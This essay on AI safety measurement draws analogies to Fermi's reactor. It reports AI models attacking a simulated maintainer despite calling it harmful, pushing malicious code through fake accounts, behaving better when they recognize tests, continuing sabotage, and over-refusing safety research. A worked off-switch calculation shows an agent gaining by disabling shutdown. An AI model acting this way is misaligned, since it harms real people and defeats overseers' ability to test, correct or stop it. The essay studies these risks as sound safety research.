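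Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newer models, which never attacked. Better training could explain this, but its written reasoning also mentioned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that mentioned this generally did not attack.

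A test that records only attacks cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a model recognizes the test in a fraction s of all runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in a fraction a of the other runs. The researchers will see an attack rate of a × (1 − s). The figures in the table are invented.

| Model | Attack rate when it does not recognize a test | Share of runs in which it recognizes the test | Attack rate in the test |
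|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Newer model with better training | 6% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Newer model that is only better at recognizing tests | 60% | 91% | 5.4% |

The two newer models look identical in the test, but one would be ten times as likely as the other to attack in real use if neither mistook real use for a test. Reading the models' reasoning helps only if they write down that they have recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

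Recognizing a simulation can also make behavior worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons for believing this were often bad. For example, it treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. A model may attack because it concludes that nobody real will suffer, or hold back because it concludes that someone is checking its alignment. Researchers do not know the size or even the direction of the resulting error, so they cannot correct for it as physicists correct for the neutrons that a foil absorbs.

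The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They are trying to make their simulations more realistic. In the meantime, they recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model describes its situation as a simulation, partly because some models do the same in real use.

Training may have a similar problem. Christiano accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that, above some level of ability, AIs with a wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so would help them keep their influence over the world. Their performance would then reveal little about their goals, a problem that piles don't have and that makes it harder to correct an AI at every stage, as Christiano hopes to do.

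### Does a finding about one model hold for the next?

AISI's tests over several generations of models give some evidence of which findings carry over to later models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by four models, but frequent refusals to help with safety research. In a later round, AISI found that these refusals had almost disappeared in two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have corrected the fault, which is how trial and error should work, but a prediction based on the earlier refusal rate would have been far too high.

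The later round also measured how often models continued an act of sabotage that was already under way.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Mythos Preview did worst here, and Mythos 5 was later the most aggressive model in the replays. The early test may have given a faint warning about a later model, though two results from different tests could easily agree by chance. Opus 4.7's good result was a poor guide to the next version, Opus 4.8, which frequently attacked in replay conditions where, according to its own output, an attack would cause harm. Because the tests measured different things, these results don't show that Opus became less safe between versions, but they do show that a clean result on one kind of misconduct is weak evidence about another. AISI urged caution about its figures because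 its tests covered few kinds of misbehavior and models were getting better at recognizing the tests.

The best evidence that findings can carry over between models is the mismatch between words and actions, which appeared in several versions of Claude and in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch showed up clearly in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, someone who had studied it in Opus 4.8 would have had good reason to look for it in Mythos 5.

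AISI worked in the opposite order, however, building the replay from Mythos 5's own record before running it on other models. Zinn's group likewise found xenon in CP-3 only after learning from the trouble at Hanford what to look for.

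## Does AI have a measurable threshold and a theory of it?

Fermi's team knew that the chain reaction would sustain itself once the neutron multiplication factor, k, reached 1. Their theory related k to the bricks they were stacking, and delayed neutrons made the reaction grow slowly when k was just above 1. AI developers have something resembling the threshold, the theory and the slow growth, but they have not yet connected them.

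### Treating AI research as a chain reaction

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine than they could. Its successor could do the same, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses CP-1 to ask under what conditions such an explosion would happen. He describes k as the return on investment for neutrons, and looks for the equivalent return when an AI works on improving AI.

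If k is well below 1, he calls the result a fizzle. For example, ability might grow only with the logarithm of effort. A starting effort of 1,000 units would then give an ability of about 6.908. Reinvesting that ability would raise it to 6.915, and another round would add less than 0.00001.

If k is slightly above 1, progress compounds steadily, as the world economy has for decades, and AI speeds it up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson. An explosion needs a "prompt" k far above 1, meaning the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

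He added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He did not expect anyone to predict the threshold as exactly as Fermi had, and hoped only to learn which kind of growth to expect.

### A growth equation with a threshold

Later models borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it works. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed set of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labor. Then:

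dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips, L is proportional to A. Substituting that and dividing by A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up on its own if λ is greater than β. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) expresses this condition with a single parameter, r, which has a threshold at 1. In the equation above, r is λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is 1.25 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 19% longer.

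This is the closest thing AI has to k, but research with r below 1 only slows down, whereas a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out.

Researchers can estimate r from historical data. When efficiency and research inputs both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Davidson uses invented numbers to illustrate a bias in this method. Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 computing operations and another in 2026, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10^25. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But some algorithms help more in larger training runs, and in a software-only explosion the runs would not grow much. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

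Since growth rates depend on the logarithms of these figures, the correction lowers the estimate of r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would fall below the threshold, to 0.9. Davidson thinks the real bias is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and he asks them to publish the data that would show how large it is.

Even an accurate value of r would not be enough to predict an explosion, because r can change. In Fermi's pile, k was the same with ten neutrons as with a billion, at least until heat and xenon began to affect it. In AI research, r may fall if ideas run out, or rise if AIs learn to do work that used to be a bottleneck. Ord shows that measurements over part of the curve can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve.

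He also points out that nobody agrees on what A should measure. Chess ratings are a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved steadily by rating and exponentially by strength. Reactors don't have this problem because neutrons can be counted.

### What the companies have measured

OpenAI tracks how much research its AI agents can do alone. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that they failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which is writing the software that runs finished models.

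Suppose all the tasks took people equally long, agents did their share instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace. Agents that completed 46% of the tasks would then make research about 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. The real gain could be much smaller if everyone has to wait for the tasks that agents do badly. Either way, this is the speed-up at one moment, whereas k depends on how much the faster research improves the next agents.

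Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains the following month.

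Both statements can be true if ideas are getting harder to find and help from AI is keeping progress steady. Working out k from a steady index also requires knowing how quickly the inputs grew and how much harder the problems became.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that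 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

A rival explanation is that a new training method could have caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. The same method could explain both changes, since Anthropic adopted it later, and coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain the first.

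Even if AI caused all the doubling at Anthropic, k could be well below 1. A pile with a k of 0.5 contains twice as many neutrons as its source supplies, yet every chain in it dies out. Human researchers are like the neutron source. To find out whether the reaction can sustain itself, someone would have to observe what happens as their share of the work falls.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Based on the METR findings, Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain because a shortage of chips for experiments could still become a bottleneck. He raised his estimate for the third step only a little, and concludes that progress could still "go either way"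 once AI does all the research.

### A threshold that is hard to see

Anthropic has an official threshold for the acceleration of its research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's safety policy treats the threshold as crossed when progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models at the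 time was low.

Fermi's small piles gave k to within about 0.004, a small error compared with the oxide lattice's margin of 0.039 above 1. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends far on both sides of Anthropic's threshold of 2. A pile also behaves differently on either side of k = 1, whereas nothing in particular happens to AI research when it becomes exactly twice as fast. Anthropic can use the policy to decide when to be more careful, but not to determine where a runaway process would begin.

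### What scaling laws predict

AI developers can forecast one property of a large model fairly well before they train it. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law relates the loss to the amount of computing power used, C. In a common form:

loss = E + a / C^α

No amount of computing power can bring the loss below E. Researchers find E, a and α by training small models, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a large one, much as Fermi's team used small piles to forecast a critical size. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for this reason.

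The formula implies diminishing returns. If α is 0.05, increasing computing power tenfold removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more slowly each year.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published its pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed the 13 models in that record, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven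 times as fast.

This shows that researchers could not use the laws to predict how quickly training methods would improve. It does not refute the laws, which apply only while training methods stay the same. A better method changes a or α, just as a purer brand of graphite changed k, and researchers then have to measure again.

The change may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that solving the problem let it benefit all at once from two years of human research and from computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits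 its test sample is small.

### Why loss does not predict behavior

Forecasts of a model's loss only partly predict its ability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Mowshowitz reads the data as showing that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models had become far more capable.

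Capability indexes also did not show the sharp break in 2026 that appeared in the loss. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs, which might explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") stresses that this is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

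Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Fermi's theory, by contrast, did relate the value of k to what the pile would do.

Pretraining loss is even less informative about alignment, because developers measure it before they use reinforcement learning to make a model helpful and honest. They could train two copies of the same pretrained model to behave in opposite ways, and both would have the same pretraining loss.

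### The theory of idealized agents

Another body of theory deals directly with behavior. It begins with an ideal agent that has a fixed goal and always chooses the action with the highest expected value for that goal. Researchers then work out what such an agent would do regardless of its goal.

Take an agent with an off switch. Suppose finishing its task is worth V to the agent, people will switch it off first with probability q, and disabling the switch costs it c. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − q)V. If it disables the switch, it gets V − c. The agent therefore disables the switch whenever:

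qV > c

Suppose completing the task has a value V of 100, the probability q of being switched off is 0.1, and disabling the switch reduces the value by c, which is 1. The expected value is then 90 if the agent leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. The calculation doesn't depend on what the task is, so even an agent whose only goal was to fetch coffee could have a reason to resist being switched off.

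Yudkowsky uses the pile to make the same point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Economists routinely expect a rational agent to work around obstacles, but a heap of uranium bricks does not push the cadmium rod back out or rearrange itself so that the rod absorbs fewer neutrons.

The case for this theory is that it identifies a danger before anyone has seen an example. A weak system might never resist being switched off because it cannot reach the switch or does not understand what the switch does. Someone who relied only on experience with such systems would conclude that off switches work. Fermi's knowledge of delayed neutrons similarly let him anticipate a danger before he had seen it.

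The case against it is that nobody has measured V, q or c for a trained network, or shown that a network has a fixed goal to which V could apply. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and the result may be a collection of habits that work together in some situations and conflict in others.

When the UK AI Security Institute replayed Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project, the model often described the attack as out of bounds and carried it out anyway. An ideal agent that understood the rule but did not care about it could behave this way, and so could a network with no settled goal. The two cases might need quite different remedies, and the theory offers no measurement for telling them apart.

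The four-factor formula had a similar weakness in 1939, when poor values for its factors would have put k about 15% too high. But the physicists knew that the formula applied to uranium and graphite, and could replace the bad values with better ones. Researchers don't yet know how well the formula for an ideal agent describes a trained network. For now, the theory is a good guide to what could go wrong, but it can't reliably predict how likely that is or at what level of ability it would begin.

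Even a complete theory would not guarantee success, as the loss of Mars Observer showed. Yudkowsky points out in *Irretrievability* that Chernobyl's engineers had a written explanation from first principles of why their reactor should not explode. He thinks AI companies have nothing comparable.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability could probably supply the missing constants, if anything can. Its most ambitious goal has been to explain fully the mechanisms that produce a model's answers. With that explanation, researchers could check whether a model had goals, and which ones, without relying on what it said or did in a test.

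On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from that goal. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into readable text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for deployed models, but the team says the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

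A full explanation may not be necessary, because one well-chosen measurement can replace much of the theory. Fermi's team obtained the critical size from a measurement of B², without knowing all four factors separately.

But the physicists also had good reason to believe that B² would be the same in a large pile as in a small one, and they knew how accurately they had measured it. Researchers have no similar assurance that a tool for reading one model's internal activity will work as well on the next model. They also need an independent way to check the translations, since fluent text can be wrong.

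### What would play the part of delayed neutrons?

Delayed neutrons made CP-1 controllable because the chain reaction could not grow until they were released. The feedback loop in AI research also has delays. Ord calls the time needed to go around it once the generation time, a term he borrows from fields that include nuclear physics. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and improving the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools can take seconds.

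Slow steps such as making new chips, long training runs and human decisions could limit the speed of AI progress, as delayed neutrons limited the speed of the pile's chain reaction. This holds only if quick improvements to software cannot sustain an acceleration on their own. If they can, AI research has reached the equivalent of prompt critical, which is close to what Davidson means by a software-only explosion.

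Arguments for a gradual takeoff usually rely on such waits. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time falls toward zero quickly enough, and he thinks it is very unlikely to fall that quickly. He expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over from people, then settle into a faster but steady exponential, and finally level off, without ever jumping from slow to unlimited.

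That is only mildly reassuring. CP-1 was safe because its neutron level took at least a minute to double, while its automatic rod took about two seconds to go in. The equivalent comparison for AI is between how fast models improve and how fast people can notice and correct a problem. Ord calculates that a steady tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even without further acceleration, and thinks people could not handle that either.

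The share of slow steps is also less dependable in AI than in a reactor. About 0.65% of neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed, and reactor builders can't change that. Nobody has measured how much AI research progress depends on slow steps, and the companies are trying to remove them. Whenever an agent takes over a task from a person, a delay of hours or days shrinks to minutes. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly this is happening.

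### Delays on purpose

Companies can also add delays deliberately. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

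The six-week delay happens once and does not change the rate of progress afterward. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The 14-day wait is more like a delayed neutron, because it recurs with every new frontier model. Its effect depends on how long the rest of the loop takes. The loop times in this table are invented.

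| Time around the loop without the wait | With a 14-day wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 44 days | 47% |
| 7 days | 21 days | 200% |

The wait would slow research only a little today and most when research was fastest, which is when people would most need the time. However, it applies only to new frontier models at one company, and the company can drop it if a rival is catching up. The delayed neutrons that made CP-1 controllable were a physical property of fission, so nobody could have chosen to do without them.

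A shared limit would address the problem of rivals. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This resembles Fermi's decision to stop at layer 57.

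Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. A limit on loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so a company that reached it would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, even though that stage has alignment problems of its own. The company could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

Waiting a month at layer 57 would not have brought CP-1 any closer to prompt critical, but an AI company could come out of a pause with better methods and more chips, and then improve its models much faster than before. Something like this may have already happened at OpenAI, where, according to gw, pretraining stalled for two years and much of the delayed progress then arrived within months.
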